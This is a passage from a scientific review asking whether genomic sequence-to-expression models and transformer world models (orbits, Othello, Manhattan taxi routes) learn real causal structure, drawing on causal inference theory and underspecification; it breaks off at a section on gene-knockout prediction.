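The strongest support for the original hypothesis comes from *Training deep learning models on personalized genomic sequences improves variant effect prediction* (He, Palamuttam and Danko, 2025). Their network, CLIPNET, takes 1,000 letters of DNA and predicts where and how often cells start copying it into RNA, an early, local step in gene expression. The team trained CLIPNET on data from 58 Yoruba cell lines. For comparison, they trained the same network on the same measurements but replaced everyone's DNA with the reference sequence.

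The two versions predicted differences between places in the genome almost equally well, but the personal version was clearly better at predicting the effects of variants. The reference version predicted no effect for 17% of the variants known to change the amount of copying.

He and colleagues tested each variant with networks that had not trained on its chromosome. Their result therefore comes from the harder split, which tests predictions in new regions, although the measured effects came from the same group of people as the training data. Training on variation in some parts of the genome improved predictions in others.

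The main score measures how well the network predicts the size of a variant's effect but ignores its direction, which the expression models often get wrong. For each variant, He and colleagues compared the pattern of copying in people with two copies of one version with the pattern in people with two copies of the other. They reduced the difference to its overall length, the square root of the summed squares, which is never negative. The score would therefore stay the same if the network predicted every increase as a decrease.

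The advantage did carry over to another kind of experiment. The team fine-tuned both versions on data from a leukaemia cell line and used them to identify variants that change activity in a reporter assay, again on chromosomes left out of training. The version first trained on personal genomes did better, but by a smaller margin (p = 0.038).

He and colleagues think expression is harder because a model has to learn how DNA affects the activity of each regulatory element and, at the same time, how the elements around a gene combine their effects. It has only about 20,000 genes to learn both from. They propose learning the local effects first, with personal genomes, and then building an expression model on top of them. Nobody in these studies has yet shown that such a model predicts differences between people at new genes.

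Another source of data is hybrid mice, whose parents come from different inbred strains. Each cell contains two versions of a gene in identical surroundings, so age, diet and illness cannot explain a difference between them. According to a conference abstract from ISCB, a computational biology society, training on measurements that separate the two versions improved predictions of the differences, but training on hundreds of human genomes did not help with unseen genes.

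### The claims for VariantFormer

The most ambitious claims come from Biohub, a research organisation that trained VariantFormer, a network with 1.2 billion parameters, on personal genomes. Biohub used about 21,000 RNA samples from 2,330 donors, many more than in the other studies. Its *Genomics research for all* describes the model as the best to date at predicting how expression varies between individuals. According to the abstract of *VariantFormer*, the model is robust across ancestries and estimates eQTL effects better than earlier methods, particularly for less common variants.

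For protein-coding genes, Biohub reports an improvement of 2.2% over linear methods based on people's variants and 3.9% over Enformer. These figures are hard to reconcile with the cross-individual correlations in the 2023 studies, where linear methods did so much better than Enformer that no model could be only slightly better than both. Either Biohub compared against a retrained Enformer, or its score includes differences between genes, which Enformer predicts well.

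The same doubt applies to the results for cancer cell lines, which contain many mutations that no donor carried. Biohub reports correlations of 0.76 to 0.85 for VariantFormer and 0.55 to 0.75 for other DNA models. If each correlation was calculated across the genes of one cell line, as the wording suggests, a model could score well by predicting each gene's usual activity, without using the mutations.

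Biohub also replaced variants of the gene *APOE* in patients' genomes by computer. The model's risk score for Alzheimer's disease rose with the variant known to increase risk and fell with the protective one. Both variants are common, so many training donors would have carried them, which makes this too a test on familiar variants. Neither the announcement nor the abstract reports cross-individual correlations for genes left out of training, the test that Variformer, SAGE-net and the fine-tuned Enformer all failed.

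## Does the gap show a failure to learn causes?

If a model predicts that an edit will lower a gene's expression and the edit raises it, its causal prediction is wrong, however well it ranks genes. In that sense, the gap does show a failure to learn causes. What else the gap shows depends on the source of the errors. The training data may not have determined the right answer, the networks may have learned a shortcut, or the models may leave out the relevant biology.

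### Seeing, doing and imagining

The computer scientist Judea Pearl divides questions about causes and effects into three levels. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) gives each level a formal language and proves how the levels are related.

| Level | Activity | Example for a gene |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Seeing | Do people with a T near this gene have less of its RNA? |
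| Intervention | Doing | If someone edited the C into a T, would the RNA fall? |
| Counterfactual | Imagining | This person has a T and little RNA. Would there have been more with a C? |

Association concerns P(y | x), the probability of y among the cases where X happens to be x. Intervention concerns P(y | do(x)), the probability of y if someone sets X to x from outside. A counterfactual concerns what would have happened, in a case whose outcome is already known, if X had been different.

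An association and the effect of an intervention can have opposite signs. In an example from Bareinboim and colleagues, survival is 43 percentage points higher among patients who take a drug than among those who don't. But if everyone took the drug, 25% would survive, compared with 40% if nobody did. Treated patients survive only if they have a certain background trait, and people with that trait are also more likely to take the drug. At the counterfactual level, only about 2% of the patients who died without the drug would have survived with it. No experiment could check this directly, because nobody can go back and treat patients who have died.

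The causal hierarchy theorem states that the facts at one level almost never determine the facts at the next. A causal system here is a list of formulas that each compute one variable from other variables and random background factors. If a system is drawn at random from any smooth distribution, the probability that a lower level determines a higher one is zero. There are no exceptions between association and intervention, as *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) also points out. For every system, there is another with the same associations but different effects of intervention.

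Bareinboim and colleagues construct such a pair of systems from two fair coins, flipped for each patient. In one system, the first coin determines whether the patient gets a treatment and the second determines whether the patient recovers, so the treatment has no effect. In the other, patients get the treatment when the coins match. They recover if the first coin is heads, or if they are treated when the first coin is tails and the second is heads. That last case never arises unless someone intervenes, because treated patients otherwise always have matching coins. Without intervention, all four combinations of treatment and recovery are therefore equally common in both systems. But if a doctor treats everyone, half the patients recover in the first system and three-quarters in the second.

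The theorem allows learning about causes from observations, but only with assumptions, and some good ones are available for DNA. A gene's expression cannot rewrite inherited DNA. A network trained on a single genome, as Sasse and colleagues stress, also isn't exposed to linkage disequilibrium, so its errors can't come from the usual confounding in association studies. If nothing else influenced both a sequence and its expression, P(y | x) would equal P(y | do(x)) for every sequence x in the training data. The difficulty is in predicting expression for sequences outside that data.

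### Two features that always occur together

Suppose two short DNA features, P and M, affect expression, and every gene in the reference genome has either both or neither. Suppose also that the true expression is 3P − M, where each feature is 1 if present and 0 if absent. A gene with both features then has an expression of 2, and a gene with neither has 0. A model that learns 2M would predict these values perfectly, even for genes held out of training.

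Deleting M from a gene that has both features raises its true expression from 2 to 3 but lowers the model's prediction from 2 to 0. If some people carry this deletion and nothing else affects the gene, the correlation between predicted and true expression across individuals will be −1, although it is exactly 1 across the genes of the reference genome.

More genes of the same kind would not help, because any model of the form aP + bM fits them perfectly as long as a + b = 2. Both the learned model (a = 0, b = 2) and the true one (a = 3, b = −1) meet this condition.

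The starting weights can affect which of these models training produces. Suppose training adjusts a and b in small steps, changing each weight in proportion to how quickly that change reduces the squared error. P and M always have the same value, so every step changes a and b by the same amount, and the difference between them stays the same. If both start at 0, both end at 1, and the model predicts that deleting M lowers expression. If a starts at 3 and b at 0, they end at 2.5 and −0.5, and the model correctly predicts that deleting M raises expression. The model gets the direction of M's effect right only if a starts more than 2 above b.

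Averaging many copies of the model would not fix this. If a starts above b as often as below it, and by similar amounts, a and b will both average close to 1, which again gives the wrong direction.

Features in a real genome seldom coincide perfectly, and the exceptions give the network evidence about their separate effects. That evidence is weaker when the exceptions are rarer. Nagai, Murphy and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics*, argue that models trained mostly on observational data tend to learn coarse associations, a "blurry vision" of how DNA regulates genes.

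In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that score about equally well on held-out data of the same kind. Such models can still respond very differently to a change.

The simplest example from D'Amour and colleagues is a standard epidemic model, where β is the transmission rate and D is the average number of days a person stays infectious. Early in the epidemic, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so the first case counts can be used to estimate only this difference, not β and D separately. For example, β = 0.3 and D = 10 give a growth rate of 0.2 a day, and so do β = 0.7 and D = 2. But about 30% of the population is infectious at the peak with the first pair, compared with about 4.5% with the second. In the simulations by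 D'Amour and colleagues, models that fit the early data identically predicted peaks that differed by orders of magnitude. The value of D at which the fitting started determined the forecast.

They found the same problem in real genetic data from the UK Biobank, a large British health study. They built 1,000 linear formulas to predict the pressure inside a person's eye. Variants that people inherit together are nearly interchangeable as predictors, so each formula used a different combination of variants, with one from each linked group. All the formulas did about equally well on British participants. Their accuracy varied far more on participants of other backgrounds, and a formula's rank in the first group was only weakly correlated with its rank in the second (rank correlation 0.135).

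D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a structural conflict, in which a model can reach the best score on an ordinary test only by using a misleading feature. For example, doctors often mark suspicious skin lesions with ink, so a network that diagnoses cancer from photographs gains accuracy by relying on the ink. All well-trained copies of that network should make the same mistake, whereas under underspecification, copies that differ only in their random seed should make different mistakes.

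### What an agent must have learned to cope with change

A model can thus score perfectly on an ordinary test and still be wrong about causes. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that any agent that does well enough across a sufficiently large set of changes in its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment.

In their setting, the environment consists of variables that depend on one another with certain probabilities. The agent observes some of them, makes a single decision and receives a payoff that depends on the decision and the environment. The changes are local interventions, each of which replaces a variable's value with some function of that value alone. Examples are fixing the variable, adding a constant to it, or swapping yes and no. The set also includes mixtures, such as a 30% chance of one intervention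 and a 70% chance of another. The agent knows which change has occurred but can't retrain. Its regret is

δ = best possible expected payoff − the agent's expected payoff

If δ is zero under every mixture, the agent's decisions are enough to reconstruct all the causal links and probabilities among the variables that influence the payoff. If δ is small but not zero, the reconstruction is approximate. Its error grows in proportion to δ, and it may miss weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find good decisions under such changes.

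The proof relies on finding the mixtures at which the agent switches from one decision to another. In a simplified version, an agent can accept a bet that wins 1 if a patient recovers and loses 1 if not. With probability q a doctor treats the patient, and with probability 1 − q something prevents the recovery. If p is the probability of recovery under treatment, accepting pays 2qp − 1 on average, so the best policy is to accept when q is above 1/(2p). An observer who sees the agent switch at q = 2/3 can infer that p = 3/4. In the coin example, this would reveal that the treatment works, which no amount of passive observation could.

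The theorem has several conditions:

- The decision must not affect the environment. This allows prediction but excludes most kinds of control. According to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), Ceriscioli and Mohan have since extended the result to sequences of decisions that do affect it.
- The best decision must depend on how the environment behaves, since otherwise one fixed rule would always work.
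- The result holds for almost all environments, leaving out finely balanced ones where some variable has no effect on the average payoff.
- The agent must cope with local interventions on all the environment's variables, including those it can't observe.

The last condition is the most demanding, and no sequence-to-expression model comes close to meeting it. Even a network that predicted the effect of every possible DNA edit might not meet it. It would fully capture how expression depends on DNA, but it might not contain enough information to reconstruct the role of the proteins in between, because it would never have had to predict what happens when their amounts change.

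The theorem also allows that a model with some wrong predictions could still have learned something about causes. Richens and Everitt expect agents that cope with fewer changes to have learned part of the causal model. So Enformer may have learned a real mechanism at *DDX11*, where it found the causal letter, and still be wrong about *GSTM3*.

Later papers specify more exactly what an agent need not learn. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves a related theorem for agents that pursue goals over many steps, and shows that an agent concerned only with the immediate outcome need not learn how its actions change the world. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random or see only part of their world. But if all states of the world look the same to the agent, its best decisions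 may not depend on the probabilities of moving from one state to another, in which case nobody can recover those probabilities from its behaviour. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) finds that an agent's behaviour can reveal the effects of interventions but not counterfactuals. It adds that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must distinguish states "that are never tested by the goals". The example with P and M is such a case because the training task never tests P without M.

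### Could the test be at fault?

The models do seem to get directions wrong. A poor test would lower the score of any method, but linear formulas did far better than Enformer on the same people.

The test could also make a correct prediction look reversed. Huang and colleagues left insertions and deletions out of the personal sequences. If people tend to inherit an omitted variant together with one whose effect the model predicts correctly, and the omitted one has a stronger effect in the opposite direction, the gene will have a negative correlation. This may explain some of the negative genes, but not the disagreement between retrained copies of a single network, which Bajwa and colleagues found for 67% of genes. The copies received the same DNA from the same people. When two of them rank those people in opposite orders, at least one is wrong, whatever the RNA data contain. (Some of these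 correlations are close to zero, where a change of sign means little.)

A mismatch between experiments might also explain the gap. Enformer was trained on RNA measured by one method, and both 2023 studies tested it on RNA measured by another. Nagai and colleagues call this label shift and warn that it makes scores hard to interpret. But Sasse and colleagues also built a small network for comparison and trained it on average expression from the same brain study that supplied the test data, and it got directions wrong too.

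### Are the effects too small to learn?

Sasse, Chikina and Mostafavi point out that two people's versions of a gene differ very little, so a network that gets the effect of a single letter right reduces its training error only slightly. If this fully explained the gap, models should do well on variants with strong effects, and averaging the predictions of several copies of a model should help because random errors tend to cancel.

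Neither prediction holds up well. Huang and colleagues found that genes with strong eQTLs were no more likely to have positive correlations than other genes, and averaging Basenji2's five copies hardly improved its results. When Rastogi and colleagues fine-tuned Enformer only on differences between people, which removed the imbalance in the training error, its predictions for new genes still didn't improve.

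AlphaGenome's larger predicted effects have the right direction more often than its smaller ones. But this doesn't show that the real effects were too small to learn, because a model can predict a small effect for a variant whose real effect is large.

Enformer also finds important variants better than it would if their effects were lost in the noise. Rastogi and colleagues compared eQTLs that fine-mapping had rated very likely to be causal with eQTLs near the same genes that it had rated very unlikely to be. The original Enformer separated the two groups better than several of the linear methods, even though they had trained on these variants and it had not. The team concludes that Enformer predicts poorly for people because it gets the sizes or signs of effects wrong, not because it fails to identify causal variants. The model 2M likewise identifies M as important but gets the direction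 of its effect wrong. The evidence from retraining is less favourable, because Bajwa and colleagues' copies often also differed in which variants they identified as important.

### Is the missing piece biology?

The amount of RNA in a cell depends on how fast the cell makes RNA and how fast it breaks it down. Sasse and colleagues note that current models ignore much of what happens to RNA after the cell copies it from the gene. Sasse, Chikina and Mostafavi add that many regulatory elements may share control of a gene. A large change in one could then have only a small effect on expression, and a model might overestimate that effect.

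A model also has no information about the state of the cell beyond what it learned for each cell type in training. Nagai and colleagues describe the cell's state as an unobserved confounder, because the same DNA can produce different amounts of RNA depending on which proteins are present. Bjerregaard and colleagues found evidence of this weakness in AlphaGenome, which predicted a mutation's average effect across two cell lines better than the difference in its effect between them.

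If missing biology were the main cause, errors should shrink when the test and training data come from the same kind of cell, and when the predicted outcome is local and simple. Most correlations should also be weak rather than negative, because a missing process can reverse a gene's correlation only if it outweighs the processes the model has learned. For example, a variant might make a cell copy a gene faster but make the RNA break down faster still.

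The evidence is mixed. He and colleagues note that existing models predict variants' effects on local features better than on expression, partly because distant enhancers are hard to account for. But Huang and colleagues used Enformer's predictions for a cell line of the same type as the Geuvadis lines, and many signs were still wrong. In Li and colleagues' test, AlphaGenome predicted differences between people poorly even for DNA accessibility, a local feature. Missing biology probably accounts for part of the low scores, but it explains the many negative scores less well.

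### Have the models learned the wrong causes?

Sasse and colleagues suggest that gene activity may differ between genes and between people through different mechanisms. Promoters largely determine which genes are active in a type of cell, whereas differences between people may depend more on long-range interactions. If so, the models have learned real causes, but not the ones that vary between people.

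The example with P and M could also include a distant feature E that every gene in the reference genome has but some people lack. The training data would contain no information about E's effect, so a model would probably give E little weight. Its predictions for people would then be uninformative more often than reversed. Training on personal genomes should also let the model learn E's effect, and what it learns should carry over to other genes.

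Long distances seem to matter less than this suggestion requires. Linear formulas lose little accuracy when they use only the variants closest to the gene's start, so most of the information about expression in common variants is nearby. AlphaGenome also predicted more directions correctly than Enformer without training on anyone's variants, so data from the reference genome contain at least some of the information needed.

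Rastogi and colleagues found that retraining helped at familiar genes but not at new ones, as did Drusinsky and colleagues. This seems to count against the idea that the models only lacked examples of how people differ. Nagai and colleagues argue instead that general causal rules are hard to infer from such examples, because people's variants are few, close to the reference sequence and strongly correlated with one another. Models might still learn the missing mechanisms from more varied sequences than human populations provide. The retraining experiments don't show which interpretation is right.

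### Shared shortcuts and arbitrary choices

A single shortcut shared by all the models can't explain most of their errors. If it did, the models should make the same ones, but Huang and colleagues found that different models often disagreed about direction. Sasse and colleagues also found no motif that kept recurring near the variants responsible for wrong predictions. Enformer's response to pairs of C and G in a reversed gene does suggest that these networks use some shortcuts.

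Bajwa and colleagues' five copies allow a rough estimate of how many errors are shared. All five agreed on the direction for 45% of the fine-mapped eQTLs (29% correctly and 16% wrongly). Suppose the training settles the direction for a share s of the variants, so that all copies agree on them, and that for the others each copy in effect tosses a coin. Five tosses come out the same one time in 16, so

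s + (1 − s)/16 = 0.45

and s is about 0.41. The other 59% of the variants are coin tosses. After subtracting the tosses that agree by chance, all copies are consistently right about roughly 27% of the variants and consistently wrong about 14%. A single copy would be wrong about 14% of the variants because of shared errors and about another 29% because of unlucky tosses. On these assumptions, two-thirds of its errors are arbitrary and one-third are shared.

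Real variants don't fall neatly into two groups, and some of the errors the copies appear to share may be fine-mapping mistakes. Even so, the pattern is closer to underspecification than to a structural conflict, which would have made the copies wrong in the same way. Underspecification could also explain why averaging fails. If the training data don't determine a variant's direction of effect, the average over copies need not be right, just as the average weights for P and M give the wrong direction.

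## Models trained on simulated worlds with known rules

When a genomic model's prediction disagrees with the data, researchers often can't tell whether the model or the test is wrong, because nobody knows the full rule that connects DNA to expression. In a simulated world, researchers write the rule themselves and generate the training data from it, so they can work out the right answer to any question, even about situations that never occur in the data. They can also check that a test is fair by seeing whether a simple method passes it when given the correct description of the world.

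### Planets and the law of gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets. They trained a 109-million-parameter transformer to predict the planets' next positions from their earlier ones. Its R² on new solar systems was above 0.9999. Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a baseline that repeated each planet's last position.

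The simulated planets obey Newton's law of gravitation,

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the star, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. A network that had learned this rule should need few examples to predict forces. The team fine-tuned the transformer on the true forces at 1% of the points in our own solar system's orbits, and its predictions for the other points were poor.

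They then fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems. To find the law its predictions followed, they used symbolic regression, a computer search for the formula that best fits a set of numbers. They ran the search on five samples of predictions.

| Sample | Formula that best fits the model's predicted force |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
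| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Three of the formulas leave out distance. The formulas' details mean little, because symbolic regression returns its best fit even when the numbers follow no simple law. But if the model had applied one law everywhere, symbolic regression should have returned the same formula each time.

For comparison, the team gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a simple method that predicts the force at a new point from the two most similar points in the training data. Symbolic regression on its predictions recovered Newton's law in all five samples, so the data and the search were good enough to find the law.

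A planet's own mass hardly affects its orbit, so the transformer could not have inferred it from positions. To keep the comparison fair, Vafa, Chang and colleagues included two labelled points from every test system in the fine-tuning data, which gave the model some information about the masses. They also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motions reveal the masses, but the fitted law was still wrong (m₁/eʳ).

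### The inductive bias probe

Force is only one of many quantities that depend on a world's state, meaning everything that determines what can happen next. For a solar system, the state consists of the masses, positions and velocities, and for a board game it is the position on the board. The same team designed a more general test, which they call an inductive bias probe. A learning method's inductive bias is its tendency to prefer some rules over others when the data fit several. With a finite number of states, the test works as follows:

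1. Give every state a label, 0 or 1, at random. This creates a new task in which the answer depends only on the state.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the model on 100 labelled examples.
3. Record the model's predictions for other inputs.
4. Repeat this for 100 random labellings, starting from the original model each time.
5. Compare the predictions for pairs of inputs across all the tasks.

Suppose a marker moves along a line of five positions, starting at position 1. The sequences "right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" both end at position 2. A model that relied on the marker's position would give both sequences the same label in every task. It would give two sequences that end at different positions the same label only about half the time.

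The probe produces two scores:

respecting state = P(same prediction | same state)

distinguishing state = 1 − P(same prediction | different states)

Vafa, Chang and colleagues rescaled both scores so that 0 means no information about the state and 1 means perfect. Both are needed because a model that gave every input the same label would respect state perfectly but could not tell states apart. The researchers applied the probe to the five-position line and to Othello, a game in which players place discs on a 64-square board and flip their opponent's discs by trapping them between two of their own. The table also includes an LSTM, an older type of network that updates a running memory at each step.

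| | Line: respects | Line: distinguishes | Othello: respects | Othello: distinguishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, untrained | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, trained | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| LSTM, trained | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

The trained models' top choices were always legal moves on the line and were legal more than 99% of the time in Othello. Yet training on Othello games didn't raise either of the transformer's scores. The model tended to treat different boards alike if they allowed the same next moves, which is a natural result of training it only to predict the next move. Its distinguishing score was 0.46 for pairs of boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 for pairs with different ones.

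The transformer seems to have learned something about the board despite its low Othello scores. When the team fine-tuned it to predict which colour had more discs, it was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for a transformer without the earlier training. The probe was also a particularly hard test here, because its inputs were the same opening moves in different orders.

For the orbits, the team replaced the random labels with simple numerical functions of the state. The transformer often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in similar states.

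*The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) raises a more basic objection, that adapting a model to test it can corrupt the physics it has learned. If so, longer fine-tuning should do more damage. In Othello, increasing fine-tuning from 50 to 500 steps hardly changed the transformer's scores, but the team did not report the same check for orbits.

### Ellipses or forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the orbit model's failure to the format of its input. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own random starting code, so the codes for neighbouring positions were at first no more alike than those for distant ones. Even after training, a linear formula could recover positions from the codes only roughly (R² = 0.86). A network that represents positions this imprecisely can't accurately calculate distances,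 or a force that depends on them.

Liu and colleagues trained transformers on plain coordinates instead, and added noise to the past positions so that the networks learned to tolerate small errors. The predictions improved, but the networks still did not learn Newton's law. When they received up to 100 past positions, a linear formula recovered the shape of the orbit's ellipse from their internal activity almost perfectly (R² about 0.998), but recovered the force less accurately (about 0.9). The networks had apparently learned to fit an ellipse to the past positions and continue along it, which is closer to Kepler's description of planetary orbits than to Newton's later explanation of them.

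When the networks received only the last two positions, the result was reversed, with an R² of about 0.999 for the force and 0.9 for the ellipse. Two positions are too few to fit an ellipse by geometry alone, but they are enough for Newton's method. Over a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + (Δt)² × acceleration

and the acceleration depends only on where the planet is now. This works because the star had the same mass in all of these simulations. In the original ones its mass varied tenfold, and two positions would not reveal it.

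The networks with the longer input made better long-range predictions, so anyone choosing a network by its accuracy would have picked one that fitted ellipses. Fitting ellipses and applying the force rule both work for undisturbed orbits, but if something knocked a planet off course, an ellipse fitted to its whole history would predict the wrong path. Liu and colleagues suspect that only the force rule would work in situations unlike the training data.

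### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Several members of Vafa's team had already found a similar gap between prediction and understanding in a study of street directions. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on routes between real taxi pickup and dropoff points in Manhattan. Each training example listed the start, the destination and then the direction of each move, such as north or southwest. The models never received the map, which has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets.

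One model was trained on shortest routes, another on routes that were shortest after street lengths were randomly altered, and a third on random wandering. Nearly 100% of the next turns each model predicted were legal. The first model also found the true shortest route for 97% of new pairs of starting points and destinations.

The team then tested whether the predictions were consistent with any single map. The state here is the taxi's current intersection and its destination.

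- **Compression** tests whether the model treats two routes to the same state alike, since the same turns are possible after both. The researchers sample 30 continuations from the model after one route and check whether it gives every turn at least a 1% probability after the other. One failure is enough for the pair to score zero.
- **Distinction** tests whether the model separates routes to different states, since some continuations are legal after only one of them. Recall is the share of these continuations that the model correctly accepts after one route and rejects after the other. Precision is the share of the differences in the model's predictions that are real.

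| Training routes | Legal next turns | Compression | Distinction, precision | Distinction, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | About 100% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Altered shortest | About 100% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random wandering | About 100% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The team also drew the street map implied by each model's routes, adding a false street only when a route could not be explained otherwise. The maps contained streets that pointed in impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. To check whether random errors could have caused this, the team added them to correct routes at the same rate. The resulting map was much closer to the real one.

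To test detours, the researchers sometimes replaced the model's chosen turn with another legal one, always leaving a possible way to the destination.

| Chance of a detour at each turn | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid routes, trained on shortest routes | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Valid routes, trained on random wandering | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

The shortest routes in the training data average a little under 40 turns, so with a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, roughly a third of them would include a detour. The model failed on 31% of routes, which suggests that a single detour was usually enough to make it fail.

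The model trained on random wandering saw many examples of recovery from odd positions, which were very rare in the shortest-route model's training data. The random-wandering model was also much larger and had far more data (91 million routes against 2.9 million). But size and amount of data alone don't explain its advantage, because the model trained on altered shortest routes was just as large, had 31 million routes and scored worst on compression. The result fits Richens and Everitt's theorem, which links causal knowledge to coping with many kinds of change.

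### Reading and editing an Othello board

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) provides the best evidence that a network can learn a world's state from sequences alone. The team trained a small transformer on 20 million random but legal Othello games. It received only the list of squares played, never the board or the rules, but its top choice for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. It had not simply memorised games, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when the team chose one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data.

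The researchers trained small classifiers to read the contents of each square from the network's internal activity. Their error rate was 1.7%, compared with about 26% for a network with random weights. Because a classifier can pick up information that the network never uses, the team also adjusted the activity until the classifiers classified one square as changed. They then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the edited board. The network made an average of 0.12 errors per position, counting both missed and illegal moves, compared with 2.68 without the edit. For boards that no legal game can reach, it averaged 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59.

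So the network used its record of the board to choose moves, even on boards unlike any in its training data. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found a simpler form of this record, in which each square is "mine", "yours" or "empty" for the player about to move. With this form, adding a fixed vector to the network's activations, or subtracting one, is enough to change the recorded state of a square.

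The 2024 taxi study also applied its tests to two of these Othello models. The one trained on random games scored 0.98 on compression and at least 0.99 on both measures of distinction. The one trained on real tournament games scored 0.00 on compression, and 10% detours reduced its share of valid games to 5%. Tournament players avoid bad moves, so their games cover a narrower range of positions. There were also far fewer tournament games than random ones, and the comparison doesn't separate the effects of these two differences.

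Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the experiment with seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. After training on the full set of random games, all had error rates below 0.1% for the next move. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, the rates rose to 3–6%, or 22–37% after training on tournament games. Larger versions made fewer errors when data were limited. Earlier training on ordinary text often made the results worse.

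*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) points to detailed studies showing that the original Othello model used "a variety of brittle heuristics" alongside its record of the board. This may be why an Othello model can pass the editing test and still do poorly on the inductive bias probe. The editing test checks whether the network uses its record of the board to choose moves, while the probe checks whether it relies on that record when learning something new.

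### A map inside the taxi model

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the internal activity of the taxi model trained on random wandering and found a largely accurate map. For 99.6% of intersections, they could tell from this activity with at least 90% accuracy whether the taxi was there. They also correctly predicted where 89% of legal turns led at intersections held out from the analysis.

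They then edited the network's representation of the taxi's position. They chose two intersections next to the same destination, each requiring a different turn to reach it. With the taxi at the first, they subtracted that intersection's pattern from the network's activity and added the second's. In 93% of 200 cases, the network then chose the turn that was correct from the second intersection. It never chose that turn without the edit, and chose it in only 8% of cases when they used patterns for random intersections.

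The model had often failed because its internal state no longer identified the current intersection. Thousands of intersections share a limited set of internal dimensions, so their patterns overlap. When a journey was long and the destination was still far away, which was rare in training, the signal for the current intersection weakened and another intersection's pattern could replace it. Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct signal after every move, which raised the share of routes that stayed on real streets from 91.5% to 97.3% and compression from 0.52 to 0.69.

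In all 146 pairs of routes that the team inspected, including the 94 that failed the compression test, the network had correctly represented both routes as leading to the same intersection. The errors arose later, when the model continued the routes. A low compression score therefore does not establish that the model failed to learn where the routes led. The implied street map was good evidence that the model would make mistakes, but it did not reliably show what the model had learned.

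By the same standard of 90% accuracy, Beckmann and colleagues could identify far fewer intersections in the models trained on shortest and altered shortest routes, only 13% and 17% respectively. The size of this gap depends on the measure, because the original study's classifier identified the current intersection correctly about 91% of the time even for the shortest-route model. But editing the position also rarely worked in these models, so the original conclusion holds up better for them.

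Changing the training objective also helps. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, trained a transformer to predict its own next internal state as well as the next turn. This objective favors keeping a compact record of where the network is. On the random-wandering data, compression was 0.71, compared with 0.65 after ordinary training of the same length. With 75% detours, the share of valid routes rose from 85% to 95%. The map implied by the model's routes still contained some false streets.

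In that study, training a model to predict several turns at once also raised the detour score to 95% but left compression at 0.64. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) found that this method did improve compression, so the evidence is mixed.

Beckmann and colleagues compared the large random-wandering model with one whose internal layers were about a quarter as wide. The smaller model stayed on real streets more often (96.7% versus 91.5%) and had the same compression score.

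### From small models to large ones

A simulation can prove that a model can predict almost perfectly with a wrong rule, but it can't show how often this happens elsewhere. In Othello alone, some models represented the board almost completely and others had very poor consistency, depending on the games used for training. The tests also require researchers to be able to list or calculate the true states of the world being modeled, which nobody can yet do for a cell or for most of what people write about.

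General language models differ from these networks in more than size. The orbit model had to discover gravity from positions alone, whereas a language model has Newton's law in its training text and, with the right tools, can write a program that applies it. A language model may fail to infer a force law from a list of coordinates, as in a small test that Vafa's team ran on three models in 2025, but may still be able to use the law when asked. Similarly, finding an accurate representation of an Othello board in a small network doesn't show that a large model tracks a conversation or a software project as accurately.

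The results apply more directly to sequence-to-expression models, which are also specialised networks that learn from one kind of data. The reference genome contains few examples of what happens when a sequence changes slightly, just as a set of shortest taxi routes contains few examples of what happens after a small detour.

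## Predicting what happens when genes are switched off

Nobody can write down the full rules of a real cell, but a laboratory can switch off one of its genes and measure how the activity of the others changes. Several deep learning models predict the results of these experiments. Many get high scores, but so does a prediction that stays the same whichever gene is switched off. Researchers disagree about whether the problem lies in the models or the scores.

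### One gene down, thousands measured

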